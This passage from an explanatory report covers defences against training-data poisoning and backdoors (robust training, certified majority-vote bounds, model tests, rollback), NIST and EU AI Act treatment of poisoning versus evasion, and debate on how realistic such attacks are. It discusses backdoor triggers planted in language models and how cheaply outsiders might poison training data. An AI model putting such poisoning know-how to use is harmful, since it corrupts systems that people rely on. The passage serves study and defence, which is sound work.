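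**Robust training** limits the influence of fragile patterns or individual examples. In the tests on small images described earlier, adversarial training undid error-minimising noise but lowered accuracy by a few percentage points, while differentially private training suppressed a backdoor but lowered accuracy by over 20 points.

**Certified bounds** guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change an answer. In one approach, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. If each example has a fixed place, altering one can change only one classifier's vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The answer is safe from n altered examples if

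lead > 2n

Many attacks on CIFAR-10 alter 500 of its 50,000 training pictures. An answer would be guaranteed against them only if it led by more than 1,000 votes. That would take at least 1,001 classifiers, each trained on about 50 pictures, and if there were only 1,001, they would all have to agree. The guarantee covers every possible perturbation, including ones people can't see, but classifiers trained on so few pictures would perform poorly.

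**Tests of the trained model** look for the poison's effect instead of the poison itself. They work best when the tester knows what to look for. Souly and colleagues' backdoors seldom responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so trying likely phrases would probably miss them. Some methods for finding hidden traits in text do not require the tester to name the trait. *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English language models, was deliberately trained on data containing harmless triggers so that researchers would have something to practise on.

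**Rollback** means returning to weights from before the poison arrived. It takes almost no work for a classifier that updates itself after release, if the operator kept the original weights. For a language model poisoned early in pretraining, the developer may have to start training again. One training run of Graf and colleagues' largest model, which had only 1.3 billion weights, took about nine hours on four servers with specialised AI chips.

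### How NIST and the EU separate the two threats

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "evasion" for attacks with adversarial examples. For systems that classify or predict, it treats evasion and poisoning as separate kinds of attack with separate remedies. Its index lists clean-label poisoning as a threat to both availability (the system stops working well in general) and integrity (the system gives answers the attacker wants). It lists evasion only under integrity. For generative AI, it places data poisoning among supply-chain attacks. The document is voluntary guidance.

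Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, against several named kinds of attack. It lists manipulation of the training data ("data poisoning") and of pre-trained components ("model poisoning") separately from inputs designed to cause mistakes ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). A provider that has defended a system only against adversarial examples would therefore not have dealt with the whole list.

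These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, published in July 2026, postponed them. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. The law firm Cooley gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
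| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Most of the high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which may include many industrial robots. The European Commission has to add requirements under the separate Machinery Regulation instead.

### Whether the attackers' assumptions are realistic

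Researchers who consider the risk practical emphasise how little an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with modest skills, a small budget and no inside knowledge. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because larger training datasets give attackers more places to plant poisoned documents, while the number they need stays about the same.

Other researchers, such as Schwarzschild and colleagues and Su and colleagues, have found that published attacks depend on favourable conditions, including a particular training recipe or access to the victim's weights. The attack on game-playing agents failed without access to the weights. Sceptics can also cite Graf and colleagues, who found that most of the bias they planted in larger models disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning.

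The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. The best evidence that outsiders can reach training data involves noticeable changes, whereas the experiments that best show faint signals steering learning gave the attacker unusual access or a large share of the relevant data. An imperceptible signal helps an attacker most when someone checks the data, as a developer might with a few thousand pictures or answers bought for fine-tuning. One supplier could also control a large share of a collection that small, so such collections deserve more research than they have received.
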